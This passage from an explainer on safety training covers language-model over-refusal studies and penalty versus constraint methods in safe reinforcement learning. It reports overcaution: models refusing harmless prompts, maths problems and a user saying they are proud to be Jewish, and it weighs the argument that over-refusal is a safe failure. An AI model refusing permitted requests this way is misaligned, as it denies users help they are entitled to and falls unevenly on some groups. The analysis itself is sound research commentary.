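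In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version of the idea by doing the training themselves. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse a request for help making a fake testimonial video. Most of the request is harmless, including the words "can you help me" and the idea of making a video. But the training example pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can also learn to associate the harmless parts with refusing. Xue and colleagues call these parts refusal triggers.

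Safety training of this kind usually mixes two sorts of examples. It adjusts the model to reduce a total error,

α × (error on harmful requests that it should refuse) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests that it should answer),

where α is between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on refusing.

Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o then rewrote these harmless versions more and more freely, until the filing cabinet request only asked how to obtain documents safely in an office.

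The experiment began with a version of Llama 3 that other developers had modified to remove its refusals. Before safety training, the model refused 4% of the harmless versions. After training with α = 0.2, it refused 71% of them and 45% of the freest rewrites. With α = 1, which trained the model only on refusals, it refused 100% and 96%. The α = 0.2 result is more informative, because a model trained only on refusals might well refuse everything. At α = 0.2, refusals became less common as the requests grew less like the training examples, as the theory predicts.

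They also found that in the internal activations of another model, Llama 2, the harmless requests it refused were, on average, closer to the refusal triggers than those it answered. This is only a correlation, but it fits the training result.

### Does more refusal mean less harm?

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, published in May 2026, tested whether models that refuse more harmless requests also comply with fewer harmful ones. It covered 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. Results on OR-Bench varied widely, as four of the models show.

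| Model | Harmless requests refused | Toxic requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

A high refusal rate doesn't guarantee safety, and a model can be fairly safe without one. Llama and DeepSeek seem to show a simple trade-off between refusing too much and answering unsafely, but Airavata and Qwen don't fit that pattern. Airavata, a model from India, refused far more harmless requests than any other model and still answered more than one toxic request in ten unsafely, while Qwen did well on both measures.

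Across all the models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect trade-off. The paper concludes that the two failures are effectively independent. That conclusion seems too strong, because the figure depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the correlation in the paper's results table is about −0.38, a moderate tendency for models that refuse more to comply less with toxic requests. There are so few models that even this correlation could be due to chance.

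A more basic problem with comparing different models is that they differ in skill as well as strictness, and a more skilful model can have lower rates of both errors. The comparison could therefore show no overall relationship even if each model would refuse more harmless requests when made stricter. To find out what stricter training does, researchers have to train the same model in different ways.

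Xue and colleagues did this with two copies of their modified Llama 3. They trained one on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on whether the answer was harmful. Both methods also used a general collection of harmless requests.

| Requests | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, not refused | 84.6% | 0% | 0.3% |
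| Hard OR-Bench requests, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Everyday requests, refused | 5% | 57.2% | 6.7% |
| Database questions, refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 2.1% |
| School maths problems, refused | 0% | 95.8% | 0% |

Both copies of the model stopped answering nearly all the harmful requests, but they also began refusing almost every harmless request that looked dangerous. The copy trained with reinforcement learning still answered ordinary questions, as one would expect if refusal spreads only to requests that resemble harmful ones. But the fine-tuned copy also refused nearly all the maths problems, which look nothing like requests for help with a burglary, so resemblance can't be the whole explanation.

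Some of these unnecessary refusals were avoidable, though. When Xue and colleagues used harmless versions of the harmful requests as the harmless training examples, the fine-tuned model refused only 1% of the maths problems and 59% of the hard OR-Bench requests. The share of harmful requests it didn't refuse rose only to 2.1%.

### How far can the measurements be trusted?

Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Röttger and colleagues had tried a similar method and found that it counted a sympathetic reply about a dead hamster as a refusal. It still ranked the models in the same order as human readers did, so the method is probably good enough for differences as large as those in the table.

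Harmful compliance is harder to measure than over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* used a second judge model to check the first. Across models, the two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% according to the first judge and 1.12% according to the second. Most disagreements were about answers that gave indirect help or came with a disclaimer.

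One of the researchers then read 50 answers on which the judges had disagreed, and reports agreeing with the first judge in 47 cases and the second in 41. These figures can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in every case.

The results also depend on which questions are asked. Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench but 1.56% of those in XSTest. DeepSeek-R1-7B answered 29.71% of the toxic requests in OR-Bench unsafely, compared with 12.44% of those in XSTest. A buyer therefore can't tell from a single pair of percentages how a model will behave with other questions.

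All the models in the audit were also at least a year and a half old by late 2026, and most had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The audit left out proprietary models such as Claude and GPT, so its figures are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

### Is excessive caution at least a safe way to fail?

Röttger and colleagues argue that developers can often reasonably tolerate some over-refusal if it makes a model much safer, because a needless refusal is a nuisance but doesn't obviously hurt anyone. Some harmless requests are also hard to allow without allowing harmful ones. If a model will explain how to stage a massacre for a television show, people with worse intentions can get the same explanation by claiming to write for television.

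This argument works best where doing nothing is harmless, but Trautman's wall-hugging robot was more dangerous than the one that moved into the crowd. Refusals can also fall unevenly on different groups of people. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, a higher rate than for any other group. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. The training was presumably meant to protect such people from abuse, but it also led the model to refuse them when they talked about themselves.

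Developers may also abandon a rule that is too strict. Meta stopped recommending Llama 2's safety prompt after it was criticized in an early version of XSTest and elsewhere.

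## How large should the penalty for unsafe behaviour be?

With no vase in its reward function, the delivery robot breaks about 100 vases per thousand trips, and with a ban on risky routes it delivers nothing. An obvious compromise is to put a price on breakages. The designers keep the task reward and subtract something for each unsafe event:

training reward = task reward − penalty weight × cost

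The cost function counts unsafe events separately from the task reward, and the penalty weight sets how much task reward each unit of cost cancels. The robot's cost is 1 for each broken vase, so its penalty weight is M, the number of points it loses per vase.

### The range of penalties that works

The robot breaks a vase on 10% of short trips and 1% of long ones, so its expected returns are:

- Short route: 6 − 0.10M
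- Long route: 2 − 0.01M
- Staying put: 0

The two routes have equal returns when 6 − 0.10M = 2 − 0.01M, which gives M = 4/0.09, or about 44.4. Below that penalty, the robot takes the short route. Above it, the robot takes the long route, as the designers want, until that route's return reaches zero at M = 2/0.01 = 200. Beyond 200, the robot stays put.

This window is fairly wide, but it moves when anything else in the example changes.

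| Situation | Short route | Long route | Stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | M below 44.4 | 44.4 to 200 | above 200 |
| Both risks triple | M below 14.8 | 14.8 to 66.7 | above 66.7 |
| Each step costs 2 | M below 20 | never | above 20 |
| Delivery earns 20 | M below 44.4 | 44.4 to 1,200 | above 1,200 |

If the designers choose M = 100 and the building gets busier, so that both risks triple, the long route returns 2 − 0.03 × 100 = −1 and the robot stops delivering. If each step costs 2, the long route returns −6 before any breakages, and no penalty can make it worthwhile because a penalty only subtracts. The window of workable penalties has already closed at a step cost of 1.2. The long route still returns 0.4 before breakages, but the robot would abandon it at M = 40, while the short route stays worthwhile up to M = 52. A window exists only if the long route offers more return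 per unit of risk than the short one. In the original example, the figures are 2/0.01 = 200 and 6/0.10 = 60.

A robot is sometimes right to stop. If a broken vase really is as bad as 100 extra steps, the robot shouldn't take a 3% risk of breaking one to gain 2 points. But if the designers chose the penalty because the robot behaved well with it last month, it may not suit the building this month.

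They could widen the window by raising the reward for deliveries, as in the last row of the table. With 20 points per delivery, M = 100 still produces the long route if the risks triple or if each step loses 2 points. But if a locked door closes the long route, the larger reward makes the robot take the short one and break a vase on one trip in ten. The short route now returns 16 − 10 = 6, whereas under the original reward it returned 6 − 10 = −4 and the robot waited.

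A penalty weight is meaningful only relative to the units of reward and cost. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent earns reward for exploring a grid and incurs a cost for falling into holes. When the researchers lowered the cost of a hole, they needed a larger weight to get similar results. They recommend setting the weight by the relative sizes of the reward and the cost.

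### What happened when researchers varied the weight

Designers rarely know the risks in advance, so they often train an agent several times with different penalty weights and compare the results. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) did this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a weight of 1, it earned the reward but incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn reward.

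Achiam and colleagues tried only one other weight, 50, so a weight of 2 or 3 might have worked. The upper end of the delivery robot's window is only 4.5 times the lower end, and a designer who tried M = 44 and then M = 220 would miss it. Achiam and colleagues' result shows that the workable range in their task is narrow, if there is one. They were also arguing for their own algorithm, which sets the weight automatically.

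Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, found an even sharper jump in a simulation of the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, on rough ground. The robot was rewarded for forward speed and penalised mainly for the power its motors used, but also for its legs hitting its body, so this tested wear and efficiency more than danger.

| Penalty weight | Average speed (m/s) | Average cost (watts) |
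|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0 | 55 |
| 0.001 | 1.25 | 775 |
| 0.0003 | 1.24 | 1,557 |
| 0.0001 | 1.24 | 1,656 |

The researchers wanted a moderate speed, but none of the penalty weights produced one. Each robot either stood still or reached the end of the course before time ran out. The penalty still affected the robots that ran, since the one with a weight of 0.001 used less than half as much power as the one with 0.0001 at the same speed.

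Changing the task reward helped more than changing the penalty weight. When Bohez and colleagues stopped rewarding speed above a target of 0.5 m/s, the robot with a weight of 0.001 averaged 0.63 m/s and used 251 watts. The robot with a weight of 0.003 didn't move at this or any other target they tried. With a weight that the algorithm adjusted during training, the robot averaged 0.55 m/s and used 143 watts.

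These figures also suggest that the objective favoured walking at a weight of 0.003, although the robot trained with that weight stood still. If the published units are the ones used in training, walking at 0.55 m/s for 143 watts scores 0.55 − 0.003 × 143 = 0.12, while standing still scores −0.003 × 55 = −0.16. Training probably failed to find walking because an untrained Minitaur wastes power thrashing about and stops moving before it can discover how to walk, like the beginner delivery robot that gives up before it learns to steer.

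A penalty weight that suits one robot may not suit another. In *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) tried eight weights from 0.00001 to 100 on five simulated robots, with a limit on the average force their motors could apply, and found none that was good for all five. Weights of 0.1 or less usually brought more reward and more violations than larger ones. The difficulty was partly due to their learning method, which bred new policies from those with the highest task reward and ignored the penalty at that stage.

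### A sweep on a therapy chatbot

Developers can add the same kind of penalty when they train a language model. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to hold therapy sessions with simulated patients. Another language model graded each session on nine skills, using a scale designed for human therapists. This grader also flagged four kinds of safety failure, such as giving medical advice or failing to respond to a crisis. The reward was the combined skill scores minus the penalty weight for each flag.

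| Model | Average skill (0 to 1) | Safety violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Trained with weight 0 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Trained with weight 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

Training for skill alone made the model slightly less safe. It failed to deal with a crisis in 70% of sessions, compared with 10% for the model trained with a penalty. The penalty didn't make the model less skilful, so there was no trade-off between safety and usefulness over this range.

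Huang and colleagues also tried weights of 0.2 and 1.0. They say training was unstable because the total reward was often negative early on and the model explored too little, but they give no scores for these runs. Whether a weight of 0.2 would make the early reward negative depends on whether the nine skill scores are summed or averaged. The paper's formula sums them, so the untrained model would get about 1.4 points for skill and lose only about 0.3 to the penalty. However, a caption describes the reward as an average. If the code averaged the scores, the model would start with only 0.16 points for skill, and the same penalty would make the total negative.

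A negative total shouldn't cause trouble by itself, because this training method compares several sessions with the same patient and reinforces the better ones. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't affect that comparison. A more likely problem is that a heavy penalty makes the safety flags determine which session counts as best, however skilful the others are. In a set of sessions that clinicians also labelled, they agreed with only 61 of the grader's 129 flags, although the grader missed few real failures. A larger penalty punishes the model more for each false alarm.

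The grader that supplied the reward also produced the violation rates in the table. Clinicians who read 20 sessions from each model, without knowing which was which, found violation rates of 0.38 for the untrained model and 0.20 for the one trained with a penalty. The improvement is therefore real for these simulated patients, but smaller than the grader measured.

### A theorem in favour of large penalties

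In these experiments, setting the penalty too high was as bad as setting it too low. Yet *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough penalty always exists and that increasing it further does no harm.

In the model, the designers list failure states that the agent must never enter. Other states are doomed because every path from them leads to failure, as when a robot has driven off a ledge but hasn't yet hit the floor. From the remaining states, called viable, the agent can avoid failure for ever. The designers subtract a penalty p when the agent fails. By the theorem, there is a finite threshold p* such that, for every p above it, any policy that maximises the penalised reward never fails if it starts from a viable state, and earns as much task reward as any policy that never fails.

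The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The agent's actions have fixed, predictable results.
- The agent starts in a viable state.
- Once the agent is doomed, it fails within some maximum time T, whatever it does.
- Rewards are bounded, and the agent finds a policy that is exactly optimal.

A doomed agent must pay the penalty within T steps, so the penalty lowers its return by at least γᵀp, where γ is the discount factor. An agent that stays safe never pays anything. Raising p therefore makes doomed states worse and leaves the best safe return unchanged, until entering a doomed state is never worthwhile. With time in discrete steps, a sufficient threshold is

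p* = (A + B − V) / γᵀ

Here A is an upper limit on what a doomed agent can earn before it fails, and V is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any viable state. B adjusts for the reward on the step from a viable state to a doomed one.

Dividing by γᵀ can make the threshold very large, because a short-sighted agent gives little weight to a distant penalty. If γ = 0.9 and failure can take 20 steps, the threshold is about 8 times what it would be without the delay. At 50 steps, it is nearly 200 times as large.

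Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but it gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off the near end because the reward is badly designed. With the paper's settings, a penalty of about 4.4 for hitting the floor is enough to keep the robot on the shelf if the fall lasts one unit of time, but a fall lasting three units requires a penalty of about 39.

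The form of the penalty also affects how large its weight must be. Some methods penalize unsafe behaviour only above an allowed amount, and *CSPO* (2026) points out that if this penalty is smooth, such as the square of the excess, matching a strict limit typically requires an infinite weight. For example, suppose exceeding the limit by x earns 4x in extra reward and incurs a penalty of wx², where w is the weight. The best excess is x = 2/w, which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero. With a penalty of wx, the best excess is zero once w is above 4.

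### Why large penalties still stop agents

The delivery robot stops working when the penalty is above 200. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the agent only with policies that never fail. Even the long route carries a 1% risk, so staying put is the only choice in the example that never breaks a vase. Above M = 200, the robot finds the best policy with zero risk, but the designers were willing to accept some risk in exchange for deliveries.

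If the long route were completely safe, the robot would take it at any penalty above 4/0.10 = 40, even a million, because it would never incur the penalty. The window has an upper end only because the long route still carries a 1% risk. The theorem doesn't cover worlds with chance events, but Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to those where the agent can still avoid failure. Where the agent can't, they expect penalties to harm performance.

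They also prove that penalties are unsuitable when designers accept a small risk. In their example, an agent can take a safe action that earns nothing or a risky one that earns 1 and leads to failure. The designers' risk limit allows the agent to take the risky action with probability 0.1. The agent always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all mixtures of the two actions earn the same score, so the agent has no incentive to choose the mixture the designers want.

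Unlike the sweeps, the theorem also assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not hold for neural networks, which the robots and the chatbot all used, and that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration. This probably happened to the Minitaur, which stood still when walking would have scored better. It may also have happened to the ant, but Achiam and colleagues' results don't show whether a better policy existed at a weight of 5.

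Large penalties also make learning noisier. Training estimates how to adjust the policy from a limited number of attempts, and a rare, heavy penalty makes those estimates vary widely. At M = 100, a trip on the long route returns 2 if no vase breaks and −98 if one does, for an average of 1. The robot needs about 400 trips to distinguish that average from zero by the usual standard of two standard errors. At M = 150, the average is 0.5 and it needs about 3,600. Both penalties are inside the window, but an unlucky robot could give up on the long route well before completing that many trips. *CSPO* similarly warns that large weights can amplify the noise in training and make agents too cautious.

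For these reasons, Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although their theorem allows any larger one. Designers can rarely calculate this penalty, but they can often reduce it by improving the task reward. In one of the paper's simulations, a satellite has to hold a fixed height. Rewarding it for being near that height at any speed let it collect reward while moving too fast to avoid a crash, and making it safe required a penalty of 111. Any penalty above zero was enough when the satellite earned reward only for being at the right height and at rest.

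Some popular learning algorithms also reward the agent for keeping its actions varied, which helps it explore. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty then reproduces a strict ban exactly, because the agent always keeps some chance of taking an unsafe action. A large enough penalty can make that chance as small as designers want. Above a finite threshold, the agent's most likely action in each state is the same as it would be under the ban. Designers can therefore train the agent with some randomness and then have it always take its most likely action.

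## Do constraints work better than penalties?

To set a penalty, designers have to decide how much task reward would offset one broken vase. They may find it easier to decide how many broken vases they can accept. That number is a budget, and the requirement to stay within it is a constraint.

The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, for which the usual reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It keeps the task reward and the cost apart. The agent looks for the policy π with

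the highest J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here J(π) is the policy's expected return, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the budget. A CMDP can include several costs, each with its own budget.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that constraints are a natural way to express safety requirements. A hazard usually has an acceptable level, and reducing it further brings little benefit. Penalty weights are hard to choose, and a weight that makes the trained agent safe may not keep it safe during training.

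### The delivery robot on a budget

Suppose the delivery robot's budget is an average of 0.05 broken vases per run. If it takes the short route with probability p and the long route otherwise, it breaks 0.10p + 0.01(1 − p) vases per run on average. This equals 0.05 when p = 4/9. The expected return is then 4/9 × 6 + 5/9 × 2 = 3.78, the highest possible within the budget.

| Budget (vases per run) | Best policy | Expected return |
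|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Long route half the time, otherwise stay put | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | Always the long route | 2.00 |
| 0.02 | Short route 1/9 of the time, otherwise long | 2.44 |
| 0.05 | Short route 4/9 of the time, otherwise long | 3.78 |
| 0.10 or more | Always the short route | 6.00 |

A small change in the budget changes the robot's behaviour only slightly, but raising the penalty from 44 to 45 moves every trip from the short route to the long one. The budget also works better when the building changes. If both risks triple, the robot stops delivering under a penalty of 100, but under a budget of 0.05 it keeps delivering and takes the short route on about 7% of trips.

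But the designers wanted the robot to take the long route every time. Any penalty between 44.4 and 200 achieves this, but only a budget of exactly 0.01 does. With a budget of 0.05, the robot breaks five times as many vases as they wanted, because breakage within the budget doesn't reduce its reward. With a budget of 0.005, it makes only half its deliveries. A constraint is therefore the better choice when designers know how much breakage to allow, and a penalty is better when they know how much reward to subtract for each broken vase.

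### Letting the algorithm set the penalty

Most algorithms for CMDPs turn the budget back into a penalty, but they adjust the penalty weight during training. This adjustable weight is the Lagrange multiplier, λ (lambda). The algorithm works with the expression

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

It changes the policy to make L larger and changes the multiplier to make L smaller, without letting λ fall below zero. Each round of training has four steps:

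1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the algorithm records the rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the task reward minus λ times the cost.
3. It compares the average cost with the budget.
4. It adds η × (average cost − d) to λ, where η is a step size, and resets λ to zero if the result is negative.

So λ rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under budget. For the delivery robot, we can set the budget to 0.05, the step size to 100 and the starting λ to 0, and assume the robot always switches at once to whichever route scores better. The short route is over budget by 0.05, so λ rises by 5 each round. After nine rounds λ reaches 45, just above the tipping point of 44.4, and the robot switches to the long route. The long route is under budget by 0.04, so λ drops to 41 and the robot goes back to the short route.

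From then on, the multiplier keeps bouncing around 44.4 and the robot keeps switching routes. It takes the short route in four of every nine rounds and the long route in the other five. That is the right mixture on average, but no single round has the right policy. After training stops, the robot always takes the same route, so it either breaks 100 vases per thousand runs or earns 2 instead of 3.78.

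### Why the right multiplier is not enough

Setting λ exactly at the tipping point doesn't help, because both routes and every mixture of them then return about 1.56 after the penalty. No fixed penalty therefore singles out the mixture with 4/9. The safe and risky actions in Massiani and colleagues' example tied in the same way.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that this is a general problem. The paper calls the mistake behind it the "scalarization fallacy", which is to assume that once an algorithm has found the right multiplier, designers can subtract the weighted cost from the reward and train an ordinary agent on the result. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and training may well find it. If the constrained problem can only be solved by acting at random, that policy does not solve it. The correct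 policy ties for the best score at the right multiplier with infinitely many others, some of which break the budget.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks at random, always playing rock does as well on average as any other strategy, but it is still a bad strategy because the opponent can switch to paper. Similarly, the right policy must be one against which changing the multiplier would give no advantage.

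Under a budget, the best behaviour in one situation can also depend on how often the agent finds itself in another, which does not happen with a fixed penalty. Szepesvári illustrates this with an agent that starts in either a left or a right state. In the right state it can only stay, which earns 1 point for the task and 1 for safety. In the left state it can stay and earn nothing, or move right, which earns 1 for the task but loses 1 for safety. Only the next step counts, and the average safety score must be at least zero. An agent that always starts on the left can never move. If it starts there three times in four, it can move on a third of those occasions, because the safety points it earns when it starts on the right offset those it loses by moving.

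Szepesvári suggests changing the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly to stop the policy from swinging back and forth. In a simulation of a single choice between two actions, this settled on the right mixture, though slowly and with some oscillation. When the multiplier changed more slowly than the policy, the policy kept swinging between the extremes. According to Szepesvári, nearly all the learning papers that used two speeds made the multiplier the slower one. The argument is convincing for policies that jump straight to the best response. But neural networks change gradually and usually keep some randomness, which may be why a slower multiplier often works tolerably in experiments. Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that the remedy works.

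Designers may not want a random policy, since it is hard to explain why a car took a risk on one trip and avoided it on the next. If the delivery robot has to stick to one route, a budget of 0.05 forces it onto the long one, where it uses only a fifth of that budget. In larger problems, even finding out whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. If designers do allow randomness, the best policy needs it in no more states than there are constraints.

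### An algorithm that tries to stay within budget throughout

The Lagrangian method is designed to meet the budget by the end of training, but the agent may exceed it many times before then. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget as well. At each update, CPO searches for the policy with the greatest estimated gain in reward among those that behave similarly to the current policy and have an estimated cost within budget. It calculates the multiplier from scratch each time instead of adjusting the old one. If no similar policy is within budget, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost.

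CPO measures similarity by the average KL divergence, which says how far apart two sets of action probabilities are, and caps it at a small number δ (delta). Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost is then at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. Smaller updates are safer because they bring the limit closer to d.

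But the guarantee is weak for realistic numbers. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it allows the agent to exceed its budget by about 1,400 times ε, which is 14 units when ε is just 0.01. The proof also applies to an idealised update, which the working algorithm only approximates. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists no safety guarantee for CPO in its comparison of methods.

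In the 2017 experiments, CPO held costs close to the limit on several simulated robots, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. With the Lagrangian method, one four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. Its costs then jumped before the multiplier could adjust. In simpler tasks, Achiam and colleagues tried starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0. This kept the agent within its limit but could substantially reduce its reward.

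### Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, tested CPO on harder tasks and got the opposite result. They built Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. Eighteen of the environments include a safety cost, which is 1 for every step with an unsafe contact. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, with a cost budget of 25.

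They compared constrained versions of two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with CPO and with agents that ignored the cost. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, as a share of unconstrained PPO's results.

| Method | Return | Cost above budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |
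| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the budget but gave up most of the return. CPO kept most of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost, which Ray and colleagues attribute to errors in its approximations. The comparison is slightly unfair to CPO because they left out a component of the 2017 version that predicted failures and so added a margin of safety.

Some of the lost return may be unavoidable if the agent is to stay within the safety budget, since nobody calculated the best possible return under that limit. This explanation is less convincing for Doggo, a four-legged robot that learned to run and reach its goals without constraints but earned only 0% to 5% of the unconstrained return with a Lagrange multiplier. Constrained versions of a simpler robot, which didn't have to learn to walk, earned 35% to 57%. Doggo's constrained training probably failed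 in the same way as the beginner delivery robot's, so an adjustable multiplier can stop an agent from learning just as a harsh penalty can.

### Do constraints beat fixed penalties?

Safety Gym's tests didn't include fixed penalties. In the Minitaur experiment described in the previous section, an adjustable multiplier produced a steady walk that no fixed weight matched, but that task had only one cost. The multiplier's advantage should grow with the number of requirements, because designers using fixed weights would have to find several that work together.

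In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Roy, Girgis and colleagues tested how quickly the search for penalty weights becomes impractical as requirements are added. They trained a video game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. For each requirement they tried seven penalty weights, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. When the marker was the only requirement, many of the weights worked. When they added the lava requirement, just 2 of the 49 combinations produced a character that met both requirements and did well at the task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations worked.

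A finer search might have found a good combination, and Roy and colleagues were arguing for their own constrained method. But each new requirement multiplied the number of training runs by seven, while a Lagrangian method only adjusts one more multiplier within the same run.

Recent work tries to make the multiplier respond faster. The algorithm in *CSPO* adds a temporary extra weight whenever the agent is over budget, so that the total weight on the cost is

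λ + αx / s².

Here x is the excess cost, s measures how steeply the cost responds to small changes in the policy, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strong the correction is. When s is large, the extra weight is small so that the policy doesn't overshoot. The extra weight disappears once the agent is back within budget, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

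The paper tests this on nine simulated tasks with a budget of 25. The table shows the average return on four of them, with the cost in brackets. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, a robot runs under a speed limit, and the other two are navigation tasks.

| Task | With the correction | Standard Lagrangian (PPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) |
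| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) |
| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) |

The corrected method stayed within the safety limit on all nine tasks, while the standard method exceeded it on four, mostly by small amounts. The corrected method also achieved higher reward on every task except CarGoal, where the standard method exceeded the limit. Many of these gains are small compared with the variation between training runs, and an older method called FOCOPS achieved a reward of 2,871 on HalfCheetah while staying within the limit. The experiments also used different values of α for running and navigation tasks, so the corrected method still needs some hand-tuning.

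### When normalising distorts the weights

Lagrangian methods rely on the multiplier having its intended effect on training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way of training language models, can interfere with this. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm normalises each attempt's score by converting it to the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when there are several rewards and costs, the multiplier's effect depends on whether the algorithm normalises them before or after adding them up.

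Suppose that a driving model's attempts differ a lot in progress along the road, with a standard deviation of 10, but little in collision cost, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The designers give both the same weight. If the algorithm adds the two signals first, differences in progress swamp differences in collisions. Each signal's effective weight is

its multiplier × its own standard deviation ÷ the standard deviation of the total,

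so progress counts 100 times as much as collisions. The researchers keep the weights summing to 1, so the collision weight would have to reach 0.99 before the two counted equally. The distortion also changes from one group of attempts to the next. Their remedy is to normalise each signal separately and only then apply the multipliers.

Girgis and colleagues first tried both versions on a grid where an agent could step on lava or let its battery run low, with a limit of 1% on each. When they added the signals before normalising them, the agent almost completely avoided both, although the multipliers were small. When they normalised first, the agent used more of its allowance and learned more consistently. The distortion made the objective too strict here, but would make it too loose in the driving example.

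They then trained a model with 3 billion parameters to plan routes for a car. Its score for a scene is zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. Otherwise the score is at most 1 and depends on progress, comfort and similar qualities. For the constrained versions, they required 99% compliance with the first three rules.

| Training | Ordinary scenes | Scenes that need a correction |
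|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Best fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, adding first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalising first | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with Lagrange multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 |

All three constrained methods beat the fixed weights on both kinds of scene. This is the most direct recent evidence for constraints here, though the researchers tried only two sets of fixed weights. None of the constrained models reached 99% on all three rules, so requiring a rate of compliance evidently doesn't guarantee it. The model that normalised first, for example, stayed on the road area in 92.8% of ordinary scenes.

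Normalising first also has a drawback, because the algorithm no longer optimises the original Lagrangian expression exactly. A multiplier then sets how much a typical difference in cost matters within a group, rather than how much reward one collision is worth.

### Rare disasters

Even an agent that meets its budget may be unacceptable. Suppose one delivery robot breaks one vase on 5% of its runs. Another breaks nothing on 999 runs out of 1,000, but on the other run it knocks over a cabinet and breaks 50 vases. Both break 0.05 vases per run on average, so both meet a budget of 0.05.

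Researchers have proposed several stricter kinds of limit. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability of a high total cost and on the average cost of the worst runs (conditional value at risk). Wachi and colleagues also describe "almost sure" limits, which the agent must meet with probability 1. The two robots compare as follows, where C is the number of vases broken in a run.

| Limit | Single-vase robot | Cabinet robot |
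|---|---|---|
| Average of C at most 0.05 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Probability that C ≥ 1 at most 0.05 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Average of C over the worst 1% of runs at most 1 | Meets it (1) | Breaks it (5) |
| C ≤ 1 with probability 1 | Meets it | Breaks it |
| C = 0 with probability 1 | Breaks it | Breaks it |

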